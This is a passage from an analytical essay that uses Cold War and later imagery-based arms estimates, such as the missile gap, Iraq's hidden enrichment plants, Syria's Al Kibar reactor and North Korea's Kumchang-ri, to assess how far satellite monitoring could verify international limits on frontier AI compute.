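# What past imagery-based arms estimates teach about verifying frontier AI compute

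## What is being estimated, and why from outside

An imagery-based estimate is a figure for a rival's capacity that analysts infer mainly from aerial or satellite images, usually with help from other sources. From the 1950s on, the United States and other governments made such estimates of foreign bombers, missiles and nuclear plants. Archives, inspections and official declarations later showed how far off many of these estimates were. Analysts now use similar methods to study the data centers that train and run the most advanced AI, and some researchers who want international AI rules propose that governments verify compliance partly by satellite. The older estimates are the best available evidence of the limits of such verification.

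### Frontier AI compute and its units

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Developers train them on thousands of specialized chips working together on a single job. The chips sit in racks inside large halls, surrounded by power and cooling equipment. "Compute" can mean either the capacity of the chips, measured in operations per second, or the total number of operations a job uses.

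Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. A chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two. Outsiders can't count the chips inside a building, and the closest they can get is an estimate of its IT power, the electricity in megawatts (MW) available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. An H100 and its share of the server and network equipment draw very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, and at that rate 100 MW of IT power would run about 70,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same 100 MW could mean several times as many H100-equivalents, depending on which chips the operator has installed.

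The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the fraction of that peak they achieve, times the running time. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a cluster achieves a third of its peak, 10,000 H100s need about 35 days to perform 10^25 operations, a figure that often appears in proposed rules. A site with 1,000 MW of IT power, or about 700,000 H100s, could in principle do it in half a day. A photograph can help estimate the number of chips, but not how long they ran or what they were running.

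### Why compute is a candidate for limits

A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and people can carry the ideas behind it elsewhere. Chips are harder to hide and harder to make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for the risk from the resulting model, and note that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. If a government learns of a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late to prevent the run.

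Limits need not be caps. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set size and ban undeclared ones. Both could keep building with less fear of surprise. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy over time. More efficient algorithms let a training run below the threshold produce what the threshold was meant to prevent, and reasoning models become more capable by using more compute when they answer, without a new training run. Daley accepts both objections and defends compute as a workable warning sign for the near term, which seems about right but is a weaker claim than saying that a chip count measures danger.

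### Where proposals stand in late 2026

Much of the 2026 push to slow AI came from inside the companies. On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported over 1,200 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not propose a particular limit.

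Two more specific proposals followed in November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better successors without people), and pacing of the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and recalls an earlier call for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

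On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

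Whether outsiders can check such rules depends more on what the rules measure than on the politics. Measuring perplexity requires running the model, and embedded evaluators have to work inside the company, so satellites can't help with either. They could help with a rule that includes a physical quantity, such as the framework Anthropic proposed to Congress in June (Quartz, 2026). It would require testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. But this is a domestic rule, which a government could enforce by demanding the records instead.

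No treaty in force limits AI compute or requires states to declare it. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments did set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The accord that six American AI companies signed with the White House that autumn is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

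Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next round of US-China talks, due in November, would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that as of November 17 the round had not yet taken place, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would follow an alert. For now, any checking of compute across borders therefore happens without the other side's consent.

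### What a state can see without asking

Arms controllers use the term national technical means for the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to monitor a treaty without entering the other side's territory. States rely on them because letting inspectors in is risky for the host. Daley, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that a visit that reassures an inspector can also reveal weaknesses that the inspector's government could exploit in a later crisis. This was a minor problem for missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. It is much worse for biological weapons, because the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a weapons agent. Data centers fall in between. They are big industrial sites, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs, and an inspector who reads its logs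 learns about all of them.

How much a picture shows depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 meters an analyst can see that someone has cleared land and begun to build. At 50 centimeters the analyst can recognize the main data halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling towers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, while seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually takes 30 centimeters or finer. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so private groups can do this work, not just governments.

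Images taken from outside a data center cannot show its chips at any resolution, and specialists disagree about how much that matters. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can learn little from images about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this about chips but argues that images are still useful for checking visible construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The visual signs it uses come mainly from sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller data centers may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state evading a limit could spread one training run over many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a cluster needs about 7 MW, far below the size at which the visual signs become dependable. Partly for this reason,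 they would rather track chips from the factory onward than hope to detect secret data centers. But inspectors who count chips, and cameras that monitor them, require the host's agreement.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means gathering evidence about what the other side is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is complying with an agreement. Many writers on AI use "verification" for both. Scher and Thiergart, for example, define verification mechanisms as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. The narrower usage is worth keeping because better evidence does not settle whether the other side is complying.

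During the 1963 test-ban negotiations, the superpowers discussed on-site inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political decision about how much uncertainty a government would accept and, as Daley points out, did not come from seismology. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests. The parties to a compute limit would likewise have to decide how large a hidden run they must be able to catch, how soon, and with what detection probability (the chance that a search would find a site that exists). They would also have to decide how many false alarms (lawful or harmless sites flagged as violations) to tolerate.

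### The chain of inference

An analyst who wants to know a country's AI capacity has to find the sites, identify what each is for, estimate its size, judge whether it is running, add the results into a national total and, usually, project that total forward. Ignoring the forecast, the arithmetic is roughly:

national total = (1 / coverage) × the sum, over the sites found, of (IT power × H100-equivalents per MW × share in operation)

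Coverage is the share of the country's capacity that the search has found. H100-equivalents per MW is a conversion factor, an assumed ratio used to convert something observable into capacity. Analysts usually estimate IT power by applying another such factor to floor area or cooling units.

An error at one step carries into the next. An analyst who mistakes a warehouse for a data hall adds a full hall's capacity to the total. If analysts have found half of a country's capacity but believe they have found 80 percent, their total will be almost 40 percent too low, even if they measured each site accurately. Forecasting can make the error larger. An analyst who assumes that capacity doubles each year, when it grows by 60 percent, will overestimate it by a factor of about two after three years, even if the starting figure is exact.

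Adding up estimates from many sites reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. Suppose an analyst estimates 25 sites of equal size, and each estimate is typically off by 40 percent. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by only 8 percent (40 divided by the square root of 25). But if the analyst uses a conversion factor that is 40 percent too high at every site, the total is also 40 percent too high, and examining more sites will not help. Shared errors are the ones to look for in the historical record, because having many well-studied sites can make a biased total look precise.

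### How past estimates get their marks

An old estimate can be scored once ground truth is available, meaning later evidence such as inspections, declarations or archives. A useful comparison covers whether the final number was close, which step in the estimate failed and in which direction, and whether the truth fell inside the range the analysts gave. A total can be right by luck if missed sites happen to offset an inflated conversion factor, and a method that was right for that reason deserves little trust.

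Historians and official inquiries tend to re-examine failures that had consequences, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American estimates credited the Soviet Union with far more long-range missiles than it had. They seldom re-examine estimates that turned out right. This can make failures look much more common than they were. If 10 of 100 estimates were badly wrong, and scholars wrote up 8 of those failures and 9 of the 90 successes, a reader of that literature would find 8 failures in 17 cases, nearly half, when the true rate was one in ten. There is also a bias the other way, because a site that nobody found leaves no estimate to check. Past cases are therefore poor evidence of how often imagery misleads, but much better evidence of how it does so.

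Estimates of data centers can be checked sooner, because companies announce capacities and file for permits, but those documents are not ground truth either. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of Colossus, the site that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both between the announcements and activity on the ground. The sites that can be checked are also unrepresentative. The federation drew most of its visual cues from American campuses, and it cautions that operators in hot, dry countries may put substations indoors, out of satellites' view. Tuning a method on well-documented American sites does not test it in countries that publish little, where outside estimates are needed more.

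## Searching for sites

Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had ready to fire. For most of that time they had not confirmed any launch sites outside the Soviet test ranges, so they had to infer how many missiles there were. They lowered their estimates as they searched more of the country.

### Estimates without sites

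The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In November, US agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. In his account, when the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts applied the same number to ICBMs. In February 1959 Khrushchev boasted that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

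The agencies set out their joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which also record dissents. In February 1960 they adopted NIE 11-8-59, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), which put 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The drafters calculated this range from assumed rates of missile production and launcher construction. For the lower figure they assumed one assembly plant whose output would rise to 15 missiles a month, and a construction program that would rise to nine launchers a month. By mid-1961 that would yield 230 missiles, with 175 in the operational inventory and 140 on launchers. For the higher figure they added a second plant that began deliveries six to nine months after the first, which raised the three numbers to 350, 270 and 200. They made no allowance for serious breakdowns, though they noted that such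 programs usually have them.

So the range reflected uncertainty about whether the Soviet Union had one factory or two. It left out the possibility that Soviet leaders did not want many of these missiles, which turned out to be the case. Within the range, Army and Navy intelligence leaned toward the low end, while the State Department, the Air Force and the Joint Staff leaned toward the high end. The Air Force, which believed that Moscow wanted outright superiority, also forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963.

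The projected missile force implied a construction effort that analysts could look for. The drafters wrote that the Soviet Union would need up to 100 launching facilities under construction at once in late 1960 to have 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from the experience of American contractors that building a force of about 500 could occupy as many as 500,000 construction workers. According to Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter's internal CIA history of the dispute, which also appears in Bird and Bird, analysts could explain the missing launch sites because spy planes had photographed only part of the country, but they could not explain why there was no sign of such a large effort.

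### Where the searchers looked

The size of the first Soviet ICBM (the SS-6, in American usage) narrowed the search for its launch sites. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61, June 1961), the missile was roughly twice as bulky as the American Atlas and probably traveled long distances only by rail. Its launch sites would therefore be large, fixed installations on rail spurs. Following railways had already worked once, in August 1957, when a U-2, the CIA's high-altitude spy plane, was searching along a rail line in Kazakhstan and photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam in the distance.

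But the Soviet Union had many railways. Missiles with a range of 5,000 nautical miles could cover most of the United States only from the northwest or far east of the Soviet Union. In 1960 Soviet crews fired ICBMs with lighter nose cones about 7,000 nautical miles, and with that range they could do so from almost anywhere in the country. The best region for deployment now stretched from Moscow to Lake Baikal, and within it the analysts could exclude only the major cities and places without a railway.

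Aircraft could not cover an area that size. Eisenhower stopped the overflights for sixteen months at the height of the dispute, partly because of Soviet protests. On May 1, 1960, Soviet air defenses shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which ended the flights permanently. Powers's targets included suspected launch complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and both turned out to be real.

That left lists of suspected sites, many from the Air Force. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 of them. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range, rated four as possible, left twelve undetermined and judged the rest doubtful or worse. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, describes how a successor group reviewed the evidence again later that year, covering about six sites a day. Some officers no longer needed such evidence.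 Kaplan writes that intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, gave briefings on Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs showing no missiles could not refute.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. NIE 11-8-60, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three illustrative programs, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and different agencies backed different ones. None of the agencies could positively identify an operational site. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that the other agencies' dismissal of it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation."

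The majority answered in the June 1961 estimate that the agencies had only partial coverage of the most likely regions, and that launch sites could exist undetected in large parts of the country. The lack of confirmed sites might therefore mean that coverage was poor and Soviet security good, or that there were few sites, and the drafters could not tell which. They had some reason for caution, because the agencies had often taken a year or even two to learn enough to judge the scale of earlier Soviet construction programs.

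The majority settled on 50 to 100 launchers at 10 to 15 complexes, a figure they said rested mainly on their sense of the program's pace and of what their coverage had probably missed. The State Department thought 75 to 125 probable and 200 possible, the Air Force thought there were at least 120, and Army and Navy intelligence said "a few." The majority also judged that Plesetsk and another northern suspect, Polyarnyy Ural, were operational, partly because the evidence on each site seemed to support the judgment about the other. Plesetsk was a real site, but the builders at Polyarnyy Ural had abandoned work in 1959.

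### How the figure fell

Evidence from the test range had pointed toward a small force for some time. A panel of outside experts that advised the CIA had expected the Soviets to complete 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but when it met that August it counted 25. The slow testing suggested that deployment was unhurried too. People who were sure the force was large could instead infer that the CIA had missed tests. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that the Soviets must have fired far more than the six ICBMs the agency had counted. An interagency committee looked for the extra tests and found none.

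Events at the range later provided an explanation for the missing sites. A new missile exploded there in October 1960, and launches early in 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing two new types. One of these, the SS-7, used storable propellants and needed much less equipment at the launch site. Because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, the agencies had assumed they would deploy it widely. Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, told President Kennedy on behalf of the CIA that Soviet leaders had apparently chosen to field only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for the next generation, and that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high.

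Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the West, supported this view. He first met American and British officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM program hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter judge that his testimony alone would not have settled the matter.

The pictures came from Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite program. It succeeded on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, and that one mission returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The images were much coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Analysts also knew what to look for, because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. Using photographs from June and July 1961, they identified two ICBM complexes and ruled out many suspected sites.

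U.S. intelligence agencies issued National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61 on September 21, 1961. Its declassified text, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), estimates that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Several lines are redacted from the passage on coverage, but the rest reports good intelligence coverage of more than 50 percent of the areas where deployment was most likely. The high end of the range allowed for a few operational complexes that the search might have missed.

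The drafters listed five confirmed or possible complexes. They had previously suspected three of them, Plesetsk, Yur'ya and Verkhnyaya Salda, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma. By this rough measure, the older method of chasing reports had found three of the five sites, while producing about 100 suspects, most of them empty. That probably overstates the method's success, since photo interpreters look harder at places they already suspect.

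| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| June 1961 estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 estimate | 10–25 (as of September) | no figure | 75–125 |
| Later count, from Parkinson and Potter | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The September 1961 figure was also too high, though part of the difference may be definitional, since the estimate included launchers at the test range. The September estimate's forecast for mid-1963 held up. The drafters assumed that the Soviets had six to eight complexes under construction and would start two to four more by the end of the year, rather than projecting only the sites they had found. At eight launchers per complex, plus the existing force, that makes 74 to 121 launchers, a range that includes the later count of 91.

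### What an empty search proves

The agencies dropped their estimate of a large force when they had good coverage of little more than half of the most likely areas. They could do so because an incomplete search that finds nothing is still evidence, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. Bird and Bird set a higher standard, writing that the agencies had to prove a negative and that only full coverage of every potential launch site would have done it.

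Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden site exists, and let d be the detection probability. Assume that the search never reports a site where there is none. It can then come back empty in two ways. Either a site exists and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or no site exists, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pd. The probability that a site exists, given that the search found nothing, is therefore

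p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 0.3 and d is 0.8, this is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 percent. If d is only 0.5, it is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 percent. An empty search multiplies the odds that a site exists by 1 − d, whatever the starting odds. Someone who begins 90 percent sure and sees an empty search with a detection probability of 0.5 should still be 82 percent sure. This largely explains why American agencies could interpret the same negative evidence so differently. They started from different beliefs about what Moscow wanted, and photographs of empty forest could shift those beliefs only gradually.

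A search is less likely to miss every site when there are more of them. If d is the chance of detecting any one site and misses are independent, the chance of missing all n sites is (1 − d)^n. Suppose the search before mid-1961 had only a one-in-five chance of confirming any given complex. It would probably have missed a single complex, but the chance of missing all ten at the low end of the June estimate would have been 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. For fifteen complexes, it would have been under 4 percent. The Army was right that the lack of confirmed sites was strong evidence against a large force, though it was only weak evidence against a small one.

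This can go wrong in two ways. First, the misses may share a cause. If every site lies in the half of the country that nobody has photographed, the search misses them all, and photographing the other half again adds nothing. Second, capacity may sit at fewer sites than the searchers expect. The State Department made this point in its June 1961 dissent. The drafters thought four or six launchers per complex was typical but twelve was feasible, so 200 launchers could mean 50 complexes or only 17.

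The detection probability is the share of the ground searched multiplied by the chance that an analyst recognizes a site in the pictures. At 50 percent coverage and 90 percent recognition, it is 0.45. It also goes out of date as new sites are built. A Soviet launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build, so a photograph from the year before that showed no site gave only limited assurance. The same is true of the largest AI data centers, which go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

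### Finding data centers

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public database of these sites. According to its *Methodology*, the search usually starts with text, including company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and Epoch AI's own earlier list of computing clusters. The New York Times, for instance, alerted staff to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, they scanned satellite images for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When they can't find a site in the images, they search permit files for an address, often with AI tools. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio.

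This way of searching is closer to the suspect lists of 1960 than to Corona. Reports lead to a place, and images confirm it. The accidental finds suggest that the list is incomplete, much as Kostroma did. Searchers work this way partly because of cost, since photographing a country the size of China once would cost about $140 million even at the lowest commercial prices. The closest equivalent to Corona's coarse, wide coverage is the European Sentinel-2 satellite, whose images are free and frequent.

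Epoch AI estimates that as of December 3, 2026, its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It calculates this by comparing the capacity at the sites it has found with a global total based on chip sales. American analysts in 1961 had no comparable total, since they could not even identify which factory made the missiles. The sales total has errors of its own. It rests on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The coverage figure is not an independent check on this total, since true coverage would be about 55 percent if the total were 20 percent too high.

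Coverage is also hard to raise while the industry is growing, because a database has to grow about as fast as the world's stock of chips just to keep its share. In September, coverage was 44 percent across 86 sites, and Epoch AI has since listed 99.

The missing 54 percent is uncatalogued but not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly lists data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, and has concentrated on the United States, though in November it published a study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Its database may therefore omit an older hall full of AI chips even if the owner advertises it. For the same reason, 46 percent is the wrong value for d. The chance of finding a gigawatt campus in Texas must be close to one, while the chance of finding a small hall in a country that publishes no permits is far lower.

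Epoch AI names sites under 100 MW as a weak spot because there are many of them and together they could hold a lot of computing capacity. Even a single 50 MW site could run about 36,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in about ten days at the efficiency assumed earlier.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has one undeclared site. If the site would be a 500 MW campus, and a search of satellite imagery would detect it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to 8 percent. If it would be a 7 MW cluster, and the search would detect it only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to 28 percent, which hardly justifies the cost of the imagery.

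A state that splits its capacity among many small sites can still be detected. If it spread 100,000 H100s over twenty small clusters, and each had, for illustration, an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, a search would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one. A common method of disguise could make all twenty hard to spot, which would lower that chance.

The electricity grid might help in the search for data centers as railways did in the search for missiles. A large data center needs high-voltage power lines, a substation and fiber-optic cable. The cable is usually underground, so the substation is a more useful sign. According to Epoch AI, even a site that starts on its own generators will almost always connect to the grid eventually. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, but the power cables are still visible.

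Power lines reach nearly every town, so a line alone rules out few places, just as a rail connection did. Capacity narrows the search for large sites, because few places can supply 500 MW and analysts could work outward from them. It doesn't help with a 7 MW site, which any industrial estate can supply. Technology can also make location easier to choose and so harder to predict. Longer-range missiles meant Soviet planners no longer had to build in the northwest, and on-site gas turbines let developers build before the grid connection arrives.

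Most proposals for finding hidden computing capacity combine several sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Six include satellites, five include power monitoring, five include whistleblower protection and four include human intelligence or interviews. It also notes that the proposals do not assess whether their measures would still work as the amount of computing that matters shrinks and more actors can acquire it. The formula suggests that they would work less well, because d is lower for smaller sites.

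*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that images would help most in combination with inspections of suspect sites. The missile gap supports this. The groups that worked through the lists of suspect sites in 1960 could not visit any of them, and many remained unresolved until satellites photographed them. An inspection would have settled each one in a day or so. But inspectors would not have gone to Kostroma, because nobody suspected it. To find a site like that, a government needs either regular pictures of the whole country or a source that does not start from a location. The paper suggests one such source, the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment.

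## Telling what a site is for

After finding a suspicious building, a government still has to work out what goes on inside. Soviet missile complexes were fairly easy to identify because their launch pads looked like the ones at the test range. Most industrial work happens under a roof, so analysts have to infer it from power lines, pipes, fences and the shape of the walls. American analysts had pictures of nuclear plants in Iraq and Syria but did not recognize them, and some mistook other kinds of sites in North Korea and Soviet Kazakhstan for weapons facilities.

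### Iraq before 1991

On January 16, 1991, the eve of the Gulf War air campaign, American planners had two nuclear targets in Iraq on their list, the research complex at Tuwaitha near Baghdad and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war they had eight. By October, United Nations inspectors had identified 21 facilities that had worked for the nuclear weapons program, 16 of which they classed as main facilities.

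So the planners began with about a tenth of the sites, and the main problem was recognizing what sites were for rather than finding them. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, two uranium enrichment plants, were already in the target files, but not as nuclear sites. American forces did not attack Furat, which made centrifuges, because they thought it was "a general industrial facility," as a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991). The wrong labels also distorted the damage reports. At the end of February the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that bombing had destroyed five of the eight known nuclear targets and damaged two, so the job looked nearly finished.

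Tarmiya is the best-documented of these mistakes. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay 1992), written by two of the UN inspectors, reports that analysts thought during the war that it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out, and the coalition sent heavy bombers. Analysts could tell from the Iraqi reaction that the site was important, but not what it was for.

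The Iraqi site was for electromagnetic separation. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a bomb needs a high concentration of the slightly lighter uranium-235. An electromagnetic separator, or calutron, sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve a little more tightly, so collectors can catch the two kinds separately. The United States used calutrons for its first atomic bombs and found them slow and inefficient, so American analysts discounted the method for Iraq, and most experts expected centrifuges, according to the press report in Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

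Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and also blame the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent experts. The old judgment of calutrons was out of date. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American wartime data and added microprocessor controls and fiber optics, which shortened the stops between batches. They could buy what they needed without export licenses. They ordered the large iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, to specifications that would not raise suspicion, and did the final machining in Iraq.

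Tarmiya also lacked the visible security and overhead power lines that an analyst might expect at a secret enrichment plant. It had no rings of fences or air defenses because the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 meters, and two buildings beside it held 132 one-megawatt transformers. Power came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. According to *Deception Activities*, a Federation of American Scientists page on Iraqi concealment, the site had no visible electrical capacity.

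Iraq then reused the Yugoslav builder's plans to build the same plant at Ash Sharqat. A repeated design can help an analyst, who can identify the second building from the first. But that only works if the first label is right, and during the war the planners listed Ash Sharqat as a missile site.

People on the ground worked out what Tarmiya was for. The first UN team walked through the site and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The amount of power and the layout of the main building suggested calutrons, which enrich uranium. An Iraqi defector who claimed to have worked on a calutron project as an electrical engineer confirmed that it existed, but some specialists still found this hard to believe. In June 1991 inspectors photographed about a hundred trucks carrying calutron parts out of a base at Fallujah, and Iraq then declared its enrichment programs. American agencies misjudged Iraqi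 factories in both 1990 and 2002, first by being too trusting and later by being too suspicious.

### Al Kibar

Iraq's plant went unrecognized because nobody expected its method. Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, used a design that American analysts knew well, but the builders disguised it. Analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not explain it. In April 2008, US intelligence officials told reporters it was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor of the kind North Korea had built at Yongbyon.

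The Yongbyon reactor has a tall hall with a stepped outline and had a large cooling tower beside it. At Al Kibar, the builders put light outer walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, so it looked like a plain box from above. Sharper satellite images would not have revealed the hall's shape underneath. The builders planned to cool the reactor with river water pumped through buried pipes instead of using a tower.

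In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building during construction. They showed the reactor vessel before concrete and walls hid it. The openings for fuel and control rods on top of the vessel formed the same pattern as at Yongbyon. Israel bombed the building that September. American officials told reporters they had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

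The later evidence for Syria is weaker than for Iraq. Syria cleared the wreckage, put up a new building on the spot and maintained that the old one had been for ordinary military use. IAEA inspectors, who never saw the original building intact, visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

### Kumchang-ri

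In 1998 American officials feared that North Korea was building a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had frozen its reactor at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with Washington, and a hidden replacement would have broken the deal. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, which uses another spelling of the name, lists the evidence. The diggers had removed enough soil for the cavity to hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, and nearby dams and a pipeline could be part of a reactor's cooling system. The builders had also worked at Yongbyon.

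North Korean officials first said they used the site to store food, and they asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect it. In March 1999 they accepted less. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States agreed to a pilot project to help North Korea grow potatoes and continued large food shipments that Washington insisted were purely humanitarian. But CBS News reported that Washington had pledged 500,000 tons of additional food during the negotiations.

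The cost of the visit depends on how much of that food Washington would have sent anyway. The potato project came with 100,000 metric tons, according to *Foreign Assistance* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. NTI counts 600,000 tons after the inspection and values them at about $300 million, which looks too high. The Congressional Research Service puts all American food aid to North Korea in fiscal 1999 at 695,194 tons worth $222 million, or about $320 a ton. At that price, NTI's 600,000 tons were worth about $190 million and the potato project's 100,000 tons about $32 million.

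The United States got three days on site for this. According to the State Department's account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), fourteen Americans went to North Korea that May, measured and filmed every underground area, and crossed the tunnels several times by routes they chose themselves. Excavation was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were bare rock, and nothing indicated that anyone had ever installed equipment there. According to FAS, the US government concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that its size and layout did not suit a Yongbyon-type reactor. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team went back a year later and found the same empty tunnels.

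The pictures correctly showed that North Korea had dug out a mountainside and was building dams next to it, but the analysts wrongly inferred a reactor that would explain both. The visit was still arguably worthwhile, because a government that believed there was a secret reactor might have abandoned the 1994 agreement or considered a strike.

### URDF-3

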